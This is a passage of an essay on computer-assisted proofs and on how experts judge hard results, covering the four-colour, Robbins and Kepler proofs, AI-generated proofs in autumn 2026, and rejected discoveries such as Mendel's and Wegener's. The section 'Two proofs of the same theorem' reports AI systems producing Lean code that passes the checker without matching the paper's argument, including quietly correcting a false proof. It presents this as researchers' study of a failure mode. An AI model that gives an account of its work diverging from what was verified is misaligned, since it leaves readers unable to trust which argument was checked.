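The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979, in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance*, that accepting this proof changes what a proof is. Traditionally, he says, a proof convinces people, can be put into formal logic, and is surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through and check all of it. Nobody can survey the computer's work on the configurations. Mathematicians believe the result because they have evidence that the program was right and the machine ran properly, which is how a physicist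 believes the result of an experiment. If the four-colour theorem counts as a theorem, mathematicians know some theorems partly by experiment.

Tymoczko compares the computer to an imaginary genius called Simon, whose record is so good that his colleagues start to accept "Simon says" as a proof.

Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying is a way of finding out whether something is a proof, and is not part of what makes it one. On his view, an argument is valid or invalid before anyone reads it, and computers have given mathematicians a new way to check proofs without changing the concept of proof. Appel and Haken add that people are unreliable too, since they are unlikely to catch every error when they check a long calculation by hand.

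Teller seems right about correctness. The comparison with Simon also leaves out that the referees could write their own program and repeat the computation, whereas Simon's colleagues can only ask him again. But Tymoczko was right that surveyable proofs offered something this one did not. Mathematicians who survey a proof usually also come to understand it, and a second program cannot give them that understanding.

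### The Robbins problem

A machine can also produce a proof that is short but hard to follow. In the 1930s Herbert Robbins asked whether three equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Two of them only say that the order and grouping of terms in a sum do not matter. The third is

n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x.

With + as "or" and n as "not", the left side means that "x or y" and "x or not y" are both true, which happens exactly when x is true. So the equation holds in ordinary logic. Robbins asked whether all the other laws of Boolean algebra follow from these three equations. He could not prove that they do, and neither could the logician Alfred Tarski and his students.

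In *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean*, McCune (1996) reports that a program called EQP found a proof of the statement in the title on 10 October 1996, after searching for about eight days. The proof relied on earlier work by Steve Winker, who had shown by hand that the statement would follow if there were two elements C and D with n(C + D) = n(C). EQP started from the assumption that no such pair exists and derived a contradiction.

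McCune warned that "proofs found by programs are always questionable". His group therefore had a second program, Otter, write out a proof in full detail, then checked that proof with a third program simple enough for people to inspect.

EQP's proof was short, but many steps substituted long expressions into one another in ways that nobody would think to try. People have since made it easier to follow. Bernd Dahn simplified it in 1998, and *Robbins Algebras vs. Boolean Algebras* (Grabowski, 2001) uses his version as the basis for a proof in the proof assistant Mizar. *The Robbins problem* (Kauffman, 2001) introduces a new notation that Kauffman says lets people fill in and understand the argument. People can therefore come to understand a proof even if a machine found it first.

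In 2000, every known proof of the theorem was still based on EQP's, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Robbins equation*. Understanding the proof did not make the theorem very fruitful. Argonne National Laboratory's *Corrections and Comments on Robbins Story in the NY Times* mentions a few theoretical uses, concerning the size of axiom systems, and no practical ones.

Other machine proofs have gone unexplained for longer. In 2000 Stephen Wolfram used a computer to show that a single short axiom is enough for logic. In *Who Can Understand the Proof?*, written for the axiom's 25th anniversary, he still challenges readers to understand why the proof works, and he is not sure that anyone can.

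### Kepler's conjecture and the proof assistant

Johannes Kepler claimed in 1611 that no arrangement of equal balls fills a larger share of space than the usual way of stacking oranges, which fills π/√18, or about 74%. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson completed a proof in 1998. It consisted of a long text and three large pieces of computer code, which listed the possible forms of a counterexample and showed that each was impossible.

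Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015) report in *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* that the referees of the original proof checked many details and found them essentially correct. The referees became strongly convinced that the approach worked, but they could not check every step. The proof appeared in full only in 2006, without their complete certification.

Hales had already started a project to remove the remaining doubt with a formal proof. *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009) defines this as a proof in which every inference has been checked back to the axioms of mathematics. His team mainly used a proof assistant called HOL Light. The user writes a statement in a formal language, followed by instructions for proving it. These instructions may run long calculations or clever searches, but only a small core program, the kernel, can accept a statement as a theorem.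 The kernel has ten rules of inference, three axioms and a few hundred lines of code. If an instruction contains a mistake, the kernel rejects the step and the proof fails. People therefore have to trust the kernel, but not the millions of steps it checks or whoever suggested them.

Over twenty people contributed, and one group of inequalities alone took about 5,000 processor-hours to verify. Along the way the team corrected hundreds of small errors. The most serious was in the written argument and not in the code. (The team formalised a revised proof, so nobody has formally verified the 1998 version.)

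This proof gave people a result they could reuse, as well as certainty. One of its main steps concerns the balls around a central ball of radius 1. Each surrounding ball gets a score, which is 1 if it touches the central ball and falls steadily to 0 when the centres are 2.52 apart. The step is to prove that these scores never add up to more than 12. That proof needs a computer, but the statement is easy to understand, and Hales has used it to settle two other open problems about packings. People can build on a result like this without reading its proof, as long as they understand the statement.

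### Did they prove the right theorem?

A proof assistant checks that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but people still have to check that the statement means what they intended. Hales's team represented each ball by its centre and stated the conjecture roughly as follows. For any set of points at least 2 apart, there is a constant c such that a sphere of radius r ≥ 1 contains at most

πr³/√18 + cr²

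of the points.

Multiplying the number of balls by the volume of each, 4π/3, and dividing by the volume of the large sphere, 4πr³/3, shows that this is Kepler's claim. The first term becomes π/√18, the density of stacked oranges, and the second becomes c/r, which approaches zero as the sphere grows.

Suppose someone had typed 3 instead of 2 for the smallest distance. The bound would still be true, but it would be easy to prove by comparing volumes, because balls of radius 1.5 take up so much room. The proof assistant would have accepted that proof too, but the theorem would not have settled Kepler's problem.

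Hales's team reduced this risk by also proving basic facts about the symbols in their statement, for example that the square root behaves as it should. They thought an error was most likely to be in a definition they had translated by hand between HOL Light and a second proof assistant, Isabelle. They also cited advice that an auditor should assume malicious intent, in case someone has exploited a flaw in the system to finish on time.

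Even familiar words need careful definition. Georges Gonthier led the formalisation of the four-colour theorem, and in his statement of it, which *Four color theorem* quotes, he uses more words to define maps, regions and corners than to state the theorem itself. Without the definition of a corner, the slices of a pie would all count as neighbours.

### Two hundred terabytes

A Pythagorean triple is three whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. Ronald Graham offered $100 to anyone who could say whether all the whole numbers can be divided into two groups so that neither contains such a triple. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) showed that they cannot. Such a division is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825.

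A computer can check a successful division up to 7,824 in a second. Showing that every division up to 7,825 fails is much harder, since there are 2⁷⁸²⁵ of them. Think of the groups as red and blue, and let xᵢ mean that the number i is red. The triple 3, 4, 5 then gives two conditions:

(x₃ or x₄ or x₅) and (not x₃ or not x₄ or not x₅).

Each triple must contain at least one red number and at least one blue. There are 9,472 triples up to 7,825. If a number belongs to only one triple, the program can ignore that triple, because it can always colour that number last to suit the other two. Repeating this step leaves 3,745 numbers and 7,336 triples.

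The program then split the problem into a million cases, each fixing the colours of 12 to 49 numbers, and ruled out each case by deriving one fact after another. One such fact is that 5,180 and 5,865 cannot both be red while 625 and 7,800 are both blue. If they were, 7,825 would have to be blue, because 5,180² + 5,865² = 7,825². But it would also have to be red, because 625² + 7,800² = 7,825².

The file that records these steps takes up almost 200 terabytes. At one character per byte, a person reading 25 characters a second without a break would need about 250,000 years to read it. Heule and colleagues checked the steps with a program, and also checked that the million cases left nothing out. They published a 68-gigabyte summary from which anyone can regenerate the whole file. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a second check, which used a formally verified program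 and took 2,608 processor-days. This check does not show that the conditions on the colours correctly express Graham's question, but people can check that because the program that writes out the conditions is only 19 lines long.

Heule and colleagues call proofs of this kind "a giant heap of random information" from a human point of view. They did learn a little about why the number is 7,825. Once the colour of 2,520 is fixed, every successful division of the numbers up to 7,824 makes 5,180 and 5,865 red and 625 and 7,800 blue, which leaves no colour for 7,825. But nobody has a short explanation of why those four numbers must have those colours.

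They also conjecture that for any number of groups, not just two, a division without triples must eventually fail. They write that this could conceivably be true while each number of groups has only enormous proofs like theirs, which grow so fast that the standard axioms of mathematics cannot prove the general claim. If so, machines too could prove the claim for only one number of groups at a time, however well people could judge their proofs.

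## The AI proofs of autumn 2026

People devised the strategies for proving the four-colour theorem and Kepler's conjecture, and computers worked through the cases. Between 8 September and 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced three batches of proofs for which an unreleased AI model had also worked out much of the strategy. The proofs concern some of the best-known open problems in mathematics. The model wrote them up as papers in English and formulas, so mathematicians could try to read the ones OpenAI published. Several who tried say they have learned very little from them so far.

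### A fluid that reaches infinite speed

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, to a moving fluid. For a fluid of constant density, in suitable units, they say that

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f,

where u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity (the internal friction that smooths out motion) and f is any outside force. The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid. Engineers use the equations to design aircraft, but nobody knew whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smoothly must stay smooth. The alternative is that its speed becomes infinite within a finite time, which mathematicians call blowing up. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for an answer. As Smithsonian Magazine (2026) explains, one can either prove that every flow stays smooth or find a single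 one that doesn't.

On 8 September, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that its model had found a fluid flow whose speed becomes infinite. The fluid starts at rest, and a smooth force pushes it into a vortex that spirals inward and stretches into a thin strand. The vortex's core shrinks as it speeds up, so the total energy stays finite.

The difficulty lies in the force. Anyone can write down a flow that blows up, put it into the equation and solve for f:

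f = ∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u + ∇p − ν∇²u.

For nearly every such flow, the force becomes infinite too, so the force itself causes the breakdown. The model had to find a flow for which the terms on the right grow without limit but cancel so precisely that the remainder stays smooth. In similar work, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had proved by 2023, according to Quanta Magazine, that a messy force can cause a blowup in a version of the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity.

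OpenAI says its result settles the prize problem because statement C in the official wording allows an outside force. Statements A and B concern fluids with no outside force, and the result leaves open whether those fluids can blow up.

Groups of AI agents, copies of the model that could message one another, searched for the proof. A group with about 10,000 agents working at once found it about 88 hours after the first agents started. OpenAI's staff, who acted as arbiters during the search, had also given the agents some easier problems. Nearly 100 agents proved that solutions to the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, can blow up with no outside force. After seeing this result, the staff judged Navier–Stokes the most promising of the prize problems, moved agents to it from the others, and gave them the Euler proof to work from.

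So people recognised a machine's result as a stepping stone almost at once. OpenAI does not say how well they understood it by then. They used OpenAI's AI tool Codex to pick out the most useful ideas from each group of agents.

### Believed but hardly understood

The written proof is 166 pages long. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports mathematicians' reactions two weeks after the release. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, said the paper "doesn't teach us much" yet. It doesn't explain which parts are important, which are routine, or how one idea leads to another. He thinks it could help the field after "some serious re-writing".

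Most people in the two men's field nevertheless believe the result. OpenAI had also published the proof in the proof assistant Lean, and the code compiled, which means Lean accepted every step.

A comparison with another paper suggests that a little explanation would help. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, released their own AI-assisted results on related equations a few hours before OpenAI's announcement. Buckmaster told NPR that they had rushed their papers too and that he wasn't happy with the writing, but that "at least the introduction has all the key ideas". He is not a neutral judge, because he suspects OpenAI of drawing on his work, which the company denies. Still, such an introduction is not much to ask for, and its absence doesn't show how deep the ideas are.

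### Two proofs of the same theorem

The Navier–Stokes proof that Lean checked is not quite the one in the paper, which is another problem for people who want to learn from the proof. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares parts of the two versions.

OpenAI had produced the Lean version in 17 hours with GPT-6 Astra, a weaker model than the one that found the proof. Bastounis and colleagues describe how such a translation works when compiling is the only goal. The AI system writes Lean code with the paper as a guide, Lean checks whether the code proves the theorem, and the system revises the code until it does. Lean checks only the code, so a successful check does not show that the code follows the paper's argument.

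They use a school-level example to show what can go wrong. They gave ChatGPT a false proof that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorises p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, whereas p(0) is 1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked for the proof in Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factors and returned a valid proof, which Lean accepted, but the written proof was still wrong.

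In the Navier–Stokes paper they found two mismatches. One is in Lemma 8.6, which concerns an auxiliary equation Nφ = F. The lemma limits how large the solution φ and its derivatives can be, given the size of F and its derivatives. If ‖G‖ₘ stands for the largest value that G or any of its derivatives up to order m reaches, the two versions are

paper: ‖φ‖ₘ ≤ C‖F‖ₘ₊₄

Lean: ‖φ‖ₘ ≤ K‖F‖ₘ₊₅,

where C and K are constants that do not depend on F. The Lean version needs control of one more derivative of F, so it is weaker.

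The difference comes from the proofs. Both write φ as a sum of waves, one for each pair of whole numbers k = (k₁, k₂), and controlling each extra derivative of F makes the distant terms smaller. With four extra derivatives, the terms shrink roughly like 1/|k|³, which is fast enough for the sum to be finite. The Lean proof makes them shrink like 1/|k|⁴, which is faster than necessary and requires the fifth derivative.

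The other mismatch is in the part of the proof that rules out a second solution. OpenAI has to show that the same force could not also produce a flow that stays smooth. As a step in this argument, the paper and the Lean version both bound the effect of pressure far from the centre. They use different inequalities and get different bounds, and the Lean version does not use a theorem that the paper cites.

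Neither mismatch is an error. Bastounis and colleagues say they make no claim about whether the written proof is correct. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Anders Hansen, who led the study at Cambridge, thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem. OpenAI replies that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs.

If so, mathematicians have two proofs. Lean has checked one, but few people want to read it. Nobody has fully checked the other, which mathematicians are struggling to read. This hardly matters for the theorem, but it does for anyone who wants to build on the proof. Hales used one intermediate result from his proof of Kepler's conjecture to settle two other problems. Someone who wanted to reuse Lemma 8.6 would have to check the paper's version by hand or make do with the Lean version.

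Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematics faithfully is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This claim covers all possible texts, and people can still check a particular one. The team checked two passages but found the work slow. When they asked GPT-6 Astra about the same passages, it identified the discrepancies in a little over three minutes each. The model that produced the Lean code could apparently have flagged at least some of the mismatches if someone had asked.

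### 722 manuscripts at once

On 21 September OpenAI reported in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that its model had resolved more than 100 further long-standing problems, at a pace that surprised the company's own mathematicians. It wanted advice on how to publish the results and had approached several leading mathematicians about an advisory board. They set up an independent group, AGMAI, instead. Its nine members are unpaid, and Hairer (2026) writes in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that they have signed nothing that limits what they may say in public, apart from ordinary confidentiality rules.

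AGMAI published its recommendations, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), on 29 September, after more than 600 people had answered its survey. The group first asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers cannot use. It also restates the old norm that authors should understand their paper's argument, verify it themselves and take responsibility for it. The new papers break this norm, because a person can now prompt a model and receive a proof that no one has understood.

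A week later, on 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, and a single agent produced nearly every paper from a single prompt. Andrew Sutherland of MIT advised treating the claim about single prompts as unverified until others can run the model. OpenAI followed some of the group's recommendations but did not publish the prompts or the computing time for each problem.

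Some mathematicians were impressed. One of the manuscripts reports progress towards the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how closely the prime numbers keep to their average spacing. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that the same work by a human would earn the highest honour in mathematics, "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked", according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*.

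Other papers were wrong. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, writes in Information Age (2026) that within days OpenAI had retracted three of them because of an elementary error and amended several others whose mistakes invalidated their results. The three retractions were less than half a percent of the 722 papers, counted in the first week, when people had read only a small part of the release. OpenAI said it had formalised about 300 of the main results. If the formal statements are right, those theorems hold even where the papers contain mistakes. People have to check the remaining results.

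### Needles, algorithms and particles

OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October. One concerns the Kakeya conjecture, which began with the question of how small an area a needle needs to turn around in. A set can contain a needle pointing in every direction and still have zero volume. The conjecture says that such a set is still as large as the space around it in another sense: as the balls used to cover it shrink, the number needed grows almost as fast as it would for a solid block. People had proved this in up to three dimensions, and OpenAI claims a proof for any number of dimensions.

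Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* describes the manuscript as a proof of a conjecture by Christopher Sogge about the smoothness of waves. Mathematicians already knew that Sogge's conjecture implies the Kakeya conjecture, so they could see what the proof would settle, if correct, before they had followed any of it.

The next result is a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns problems like the one about Pythagorean triples, where a computer must set n variables to true or false to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps. There are better methods, but computer scientists widely believed that the number of steps must still grow exponentially, at least as fast as 2ᶜⁿ for some fixed c greater than zero. According to the disproof, for any c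 above zero, however small, some algorithm needs only about 2ᶜⁿ steps. Hundreds of papers relied on the hypothesis to argue that various tasks have no fast solution, and if the disproof holds, they need new arguments.

The remaining claim concerns Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the forces between elementary particles. Its predictions match experiments, but nobody has shown that the theory is mathematically sound. OpenAI says its model has now done this by proving what mathematicians call the theory's existence. The prize problem also asks for a proof that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero, which OpenAI has not claimed. The proof is 1,147 pages long, and OpenAI has withheld it while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. Hindustan Times quotes the committee as saying that its members "would like to be convinced that it is correct"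 before they release it. Until they do, the claim provides little evidence about what machines can prove or how well people can judge their proofs.

### What better writing would cure

Complaints about these papers tend to treat several problems as one. Readers get frustrated when a proof is badly written, when it arrives with hundreds of others, when it is wrong, and when its ideas are very hard. These problems need different remedies.

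The writing is the easiest to improve. Lee describes a senior colleague who saw that one of his favourite problems had been solved and tried to read the paper. He told her that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". The writing put off a reader who knew the subject and cared about the problem. When revising, a competent author would add most of what Gómez-Serrano found missing from the Navier–Stokes paper, such as a guide to which steps matter. OpenAI has promised better exposition in future releases.

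Someone still has to do the rewriting, and a finished machine proof may put people off because it seems to leave little credit to win. Thurston thought mathematicians left the study of foliations partly for that reason. In October, 32 mathematicians discussed this kind of problem at a Harvard meeting. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that universities adjust their incentives as the relative merits of different kinds of work change, and that publications make more room for exposition. OpenAI tried something similar with its results of 26 October. It seeks no academic credit for them, and the outside experts who explain the computer science and physics results will receive credit for their own accounts. The experts on the computer science result include the researchers who proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

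Better writing would help less with the volume of manuscripts. If a specialist needed a month for each of the 722 in the October release, which is quick for a long proof, checking them all would take about 60 years of work. Mathematicians could share that work, but only a few people know enough to referee any one paper, and they need weeks where the model needs hours. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice* reports that a group called the Association for Human Mathematics described the release of so many files at once as a show of power and not of scholarship. Whatever OpenAI intended, readers now have to choose which manuscripts to read first. Human arbiters are limited here by their time rather than by what they can understand. The limit is less severe than it might be because the problems already have reputations, so readers can tell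 that the manuscript on the Riemann hypothesis deserves early attention without reading the rest.

Checking a proof does more to resolve doubts about its correctness than improving its style. Clear writing helps people find mistakes, and formal proofs save them from having to find every mistake by hand, provided that somebody has checked the formal statement. The retractions suggest that people judged correctness reasonably well, at least when the errors were elementary, but they don't show whether people can recognize the value of a correct proof.

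Some of the ideas may be hard to understand however well they are written up, but the evidence for this is thin. The present papers are badly written, so readers' failure to follow them is weak evidence of how hard the ideas are. OpenAI's short summary already explains that the Navier–Stokes construction has to keep the force smooth while everything else grows, but people still lack an account of why this particular vortex achieves that. A fair test would be to give specialists a carefully written version and a year or two to study it. If they could then follow each step but still couldn't explain why the terms cancel, or use the method on another equation, the idea might well be beyond them.

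Nobody appears to have published such a version by early November, but two months is a short time in mathematics. Referees spent years on Hales's original proof of Kepler's conjecture and still could not certify all of it. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, compares AI proofs to the classification of finite simple groups. Human mathematicians proved the classification over decades and thousands of pages, more than any one of them can fully absorb. He expects that understanding an AI system's proofs may likewise take a whole community of mathematicians. Nguyen works for a company that builds such systems, but his example does show that a community can accept and use a result that no single member has understood from beginning to end.

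### What the answers are for

OpenAI gave two main reasons for publishing. In September it said that the world should know how fast AI is progressing and what to expect from coming models, and in October it said that it wanted to enable further progress in mathematics. Lee suspects that the company also wanted to support the high valuation it hopes for when it goes public. A company that mainly wants to show what its model can do has no strong reason to spend months making a proof readable.

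This is close to what 25 Fields Medal winners objected to in an open letter on 11 September. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026) quotes their view that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. The letter, which Digi24's *Cei mai mari 25 de matematicieni ai lumii avertizează asupra amenințării AI* prints at length, argues that famous problems used to serve as landmarks because a solution was a reliable sign that someone had found new ideas. Other mathematicians then studied and simplified those ideas over years of lectures and discussion. Once a machine can solve such a problem by itself, the letter argues, a solution no longer guarantees that anyone has learned anything. Terence Tao, who signed the letter, told Metz in *OpenAI says its AI model has cracked one of Millennium math problems* (2026) that this is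 like having a machine lift your weights at the gym.

The comparison with weightlifting holds for students, who lose the exercise when a machine does the work. It holds less well for the proof itself, because people can study a proof after the machine has finished, while lifting weights produces nothing to study.

Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist and a member of AGMAI, agreed with much of the letter but did not sign it. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026), he argues that mathematicians have always differed in their aims. Some want understanding mainly because it helps them solve problems, while others want to solve problems mainly because doing so leads to understanding. The letter puts understanding first, and he does not want to suggest that a large share of mathematicians, himself included, have the wrong temperament. The September proof already has value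 for those who mainly want to know whether a fluid can blow up.

### Old questions and new ones

Everyone in this dispute agrees that the problems matter. In 1934 Jean Leray was already studying whether fluids stay smooth, the Clay Institute offered a prize for answering the question in 2000, and Tao calls such problems "lighthouses" that attract scientists' efforts. Kontorovich could compare the Riemann result to a Fields Medal as soon as it came out because mathematicians had spent more than 150 years deciding what progress on that question would be worth. Similarly, Go players had settled what counts as winning long before AlphaGo played.

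OpenAI's staff chose every problem they gave to the agents, so the episode tests whether people can extract ideas from an answer they wanted, but not whether they would recognise an important question that a machine had thought of and they had not. People would need to do both in an open-ended search, which has no list of famous problems to work through.

The intermediate results are the closest thing to new questions in these papers. Nobody had asked for Lemma 8.6, and it might be useful for other equations or for nothing else. Gómez-Serrano complains that the paper doesn't explain which parts are important, so here a trained reader cannot pick out the stepping stones. But he would have the same trouble with a human paper that listed its lemmas without comment, so the case doesn't show whether the problem is the reader's judgement or the paper's exposition.

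An older program offers some evidence that people can see value in working on a conjecture produced by a machine. In the 1980s Siemion Fajtlowicz of the University of Houston wrote Graffiti, which proposed conjectures about graphs (networks of points joined by lines). It compared numerical properties of many known graphs, looked for inequalities that held in all of them, and discarded those that seemed trivial or followed from others. One of its conjectures was that in any connected graph, the average distance between two points is at most the number of points in the largest set with no lines between them. Fan Chung thought this worth her time and proved it in 1988.

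Graffiti's conjecture takes one sentence to state and relates two quantities that graph theorists already cared about, so Chung could see its appeal without learning anything new. Fajtlowicz had also written the rules for deciding which conjectures were worth showing to people. A question that makes sense only to someone who has mastered a machine's own concepts would be much harder to appreciate. Neither Graffiti nor the autumn's proofs presented mathematicians with such a question.

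## Correct scientific ideas that experts first rejected

The AI proofs of autumn 2026 answered questions that mathematicians already cared about. Scientists have sometimes had the harder task of judging an idea that made little sense given what they knew, though so far nearly all such ideas have come from other people. In *Resistance by Scientists to Scientific Discovery* (1961), the sociologist Bernard Barber complained that historians had studied how religion and ideology delayed discoveries but had neglected resistance by scientists themselves. He attributed this resistance partly to the theories scientists already held, their distrust of mathematics, and the low professional standing of whoever made the claim.

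The objection to human judges concerns ideas that competent people examine fairly and still cannot use, so some of these sources matter more to it than others. For example, a professor who ignores a paper because its author is unknown might have understood it if they had read it.

### Premature discovery

The molecular geneticist Gunther Stent tried to explain cases of this second kind. In *Prematurity and Uniqueness in Scientific Discovery* (1972), he calls a discovery premature if its implications "cannot be connected by a series of simple logical steps" to generally accepted knowledge. He wanted a criterion that people could apply when a discovery was made, so that "premature" would mean more than "ignored".

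His main example is Oswald Avery's discovery in 1944 that genes are made of DNA. Avery worked with bacteria that cause pneumonia. The normal strain has a protective capsule, and a harmless mutant strain has lost the ability to make one. When he added an extract of the normal strain to the mutants, some of them regained that ability. He then purified the active substance and showed that it was DNA.

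Geneticists discussed Avery's discovery widely but did little with it. In 1950 some of the most eminent geneticists wrote essays for their field's fiftieth anniversary, and only one of the 20 essayists gave the discovery more than a passing mention. That essayist doubted whether Avery's substance was pure DNA. Stent explains that biochemists had long believed DNA to be the same four units repeated in a fixed order, which would have made it as incapable of carrying hereditary information as starch.

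Two later results removed the obstacle. Erwin Chargaff showed that the proportions of DNA's four units differ between species, so DNA was not a monotonous repeat. Then in 1952 Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase found that when a virus infects a bacterium, at least 80% of the virus's DNA enters the cell and at least 80% of its protein stays outside. Within months, biologists were speculating about a genetic code.

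Few if any historical cases fit the objection better than Avery's discovery. The result was correct and the experts knew about it, yet for eight years most of them could not build on it. One exception was Chargaff, who later said that Avery's paper had turned him to the study of DNA, and whose measurements helped make the discovery usable for everyone else. An artifact can survive as a stepping stone if one capable person sees value in it, even while the rest of the field does not.

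### Mendel's peas

Gregor Mendel, a monk in Moravia, crossed peas that always had round seeds with peas that always had wrinkled ones. The offspring all had round seeds. When he let these plants fertilise themselves, the next generation had 5,474 round seeds and 1,850 wrinkled ones, a ratio of 2.96 to 1. Mendel proposed in 1865 that each plant carries two hereditary units for a trait and passes one of them on at random. Write R for the unit that makes seeds round and r for the one that makes them wrinkled, and suppose that R hides r. Crossing Rr with Rr then gives four equally likely combinations:

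RR, Rr, rR, rr.

Three of the four look round, which explains the ratio. The theory also predicts that one in three of the round seeds should be RR, which nobody could tell by looking at them, and that the plants grown from those seeds should have only round seeds. Mendel grew 565 plants from round seeds, so about 188 should have had only round seeds, and 193 did.

This was strong evidence, but hardly anyone mentioned it for 35 years. Some historians blame Mendel's modesty and his out-of-the-way monastery. Stent finds that unconvincing and argues that the discovery was premature, since nothing in the anatomy or physiology of the time corresponded to Mendel's units, and biologists were not used to statistical arguments. The reaction of Carl Nägeli, a leading botanist, supports Stent's view. Nägeli read the paper and corresponded with Mendel for years, but remained unpersuaded.

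Nägeli had some reason for doubt. He studied hawkweeds, and Mendel's ratios did not appear when Mendel crossed them, because hawkweeds usually produce seeds without fertilisation, which neither man knew. Mendel's account also needed correction. Units that lie close together on a chromosome tend to be passed on together, so plants do not always inherit different traits independently, and in many traits neither form hides the other. In 1936 the statistician Ronald Fisher argued that Mendel's counts were too close to the predicted ratios to be the result of chance.

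In 1900 Hugo de Vries, Carl Correns and Erich von Tschermak each reported crosses that gave similar ratios, and biologists went back to Mendel's paper. Stent's explanation is that by then they could see chromosomes under the microscope and had grown used to statistics. The dates only loosely fit this explanation. Walter Sutton and Theodor Boveri connected Mendel's units with chromosomes two or three years later, when other biologists were already using his laws. William Bateson, who did more than anyone to promote those laws in Britain, doubted the chromosome theory for years. Biologists could build on the ratios before they could connect them with anything inside the cell, because the ratios kept turning up in new crosses.

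### Wegener's continents

Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, argued in 1912 that the continents had once formed a single landmass and then drifted apart. The coasts of Africa and South America fit together, and rock formations on one side of the Atlantic continue on the other. Fossils of Mesosaurus, a small freshwater reptile, appear only in southern Africa and South America. Ancient glaciers also left traces in places that are now hot.

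Most geologists explained the shared fossils by land bridges that had since sunk into the ocean. Wegener had a good reply, based on physics that geologists accepted. Continents float higher than the ocean floor because their rock is lighter, so a bridge of continental rock should not sink.

But Wegener could not say what moved the continents. He suggested a weak force that pushes them away from the poles, and the pull of the tides. The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that these forces were far too small. Wegener also pictured the continents pushing through the ocean floor, which is solid rock, and cited surveys that seemed to show Greenland moving by metres a year, though it moves only a few centimetres. His critics were right on all three points, but they also dismissed him for a less respectable reason, that he was an outsider to geology. The South African geologist Alexander du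 Toit, who had compared the rocks of Africa and South America himself, supported him.

Stent's criterion does not clearly settle whether Wegener's theory was premature. Simple steps led to continental drift from accepted knowledge about fossils and about how continents float on denser rock, but none led to it from any known force. Avery's result lacked a connection with accepted knowledge, whereas Wegener's theory connected with one part of it and contradicted another.

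About three decades after Wegener's death in 1930, new measurements changed geologists' minds. Molten rock rises at mid-ocean ridges, and as it cools it records the direction of the Earth's magnetic field, which reverses from time to time. In 1963 Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews pointed out that if the ocean floor spreads outwards from a ridge, the rock on each side should carry matching magnetic stripes. The last reversal happened about 780,000 years ago, so at a ridge where each side moves 1 centimetre a year, the first stripe should end about 7.8 kilometres from the ridge on both sides. Surveys soon found stripes that matched across the ridges, with widths that fitted the known dates of the reversals.

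Within a few years of those surveys, most geologists accepted that the continents move, though they were still arguing about what drives the motion. The lack of an explanation had counted heavily against Wegener, but geologists no longer needed one because the magnetic stripes were an external test. Even that test was hard to publish at first. The Canadian geophysicist Lawrence Morley had the same idea as Vine and Matthews, and two journals rejected his paper in 1963.

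The theory geologists eventually accepted differed somewhat from the one they had rejected, since in the modern theory the ocean floor moves along with the continents. The rejected theory contained one excellent idea and several bad ones, and geologists treated the bad ones as a reason to reject all of it. It would therefore be unfair to say that they failed for fifty years to recognize a correct theory.

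### Papers cited decades late

Mendel and Wegener are famous partly because their stories are so dramatic. To find out how common long neglect is, Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, examined the citation histories of 22 million papers from more than a century. A "Sleeping Beauty" is a paper that attracts little notice for years and then a great deal. Earlier researchers had used arbitrary cut-offs to decide which papers counted, so Ke and colleagues gave every paper a score instead:

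B = Σ (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ).

Here cₜ is the number of citations the paper receives t years after publication, and ℓₜ is the height at year t of a straight line from the citations in its first year to those in its best year. The sum runs from publication to the best year. A paper whose citations grow evenly follows the line and scores 0. If a paper has no citations for ten years and then ten in year 10, the line has height t at year t, and the gaps between the line and the citations add up to 0 + 1 + … + 9 = 45. If the same peak came in year 20, the score would be 95.

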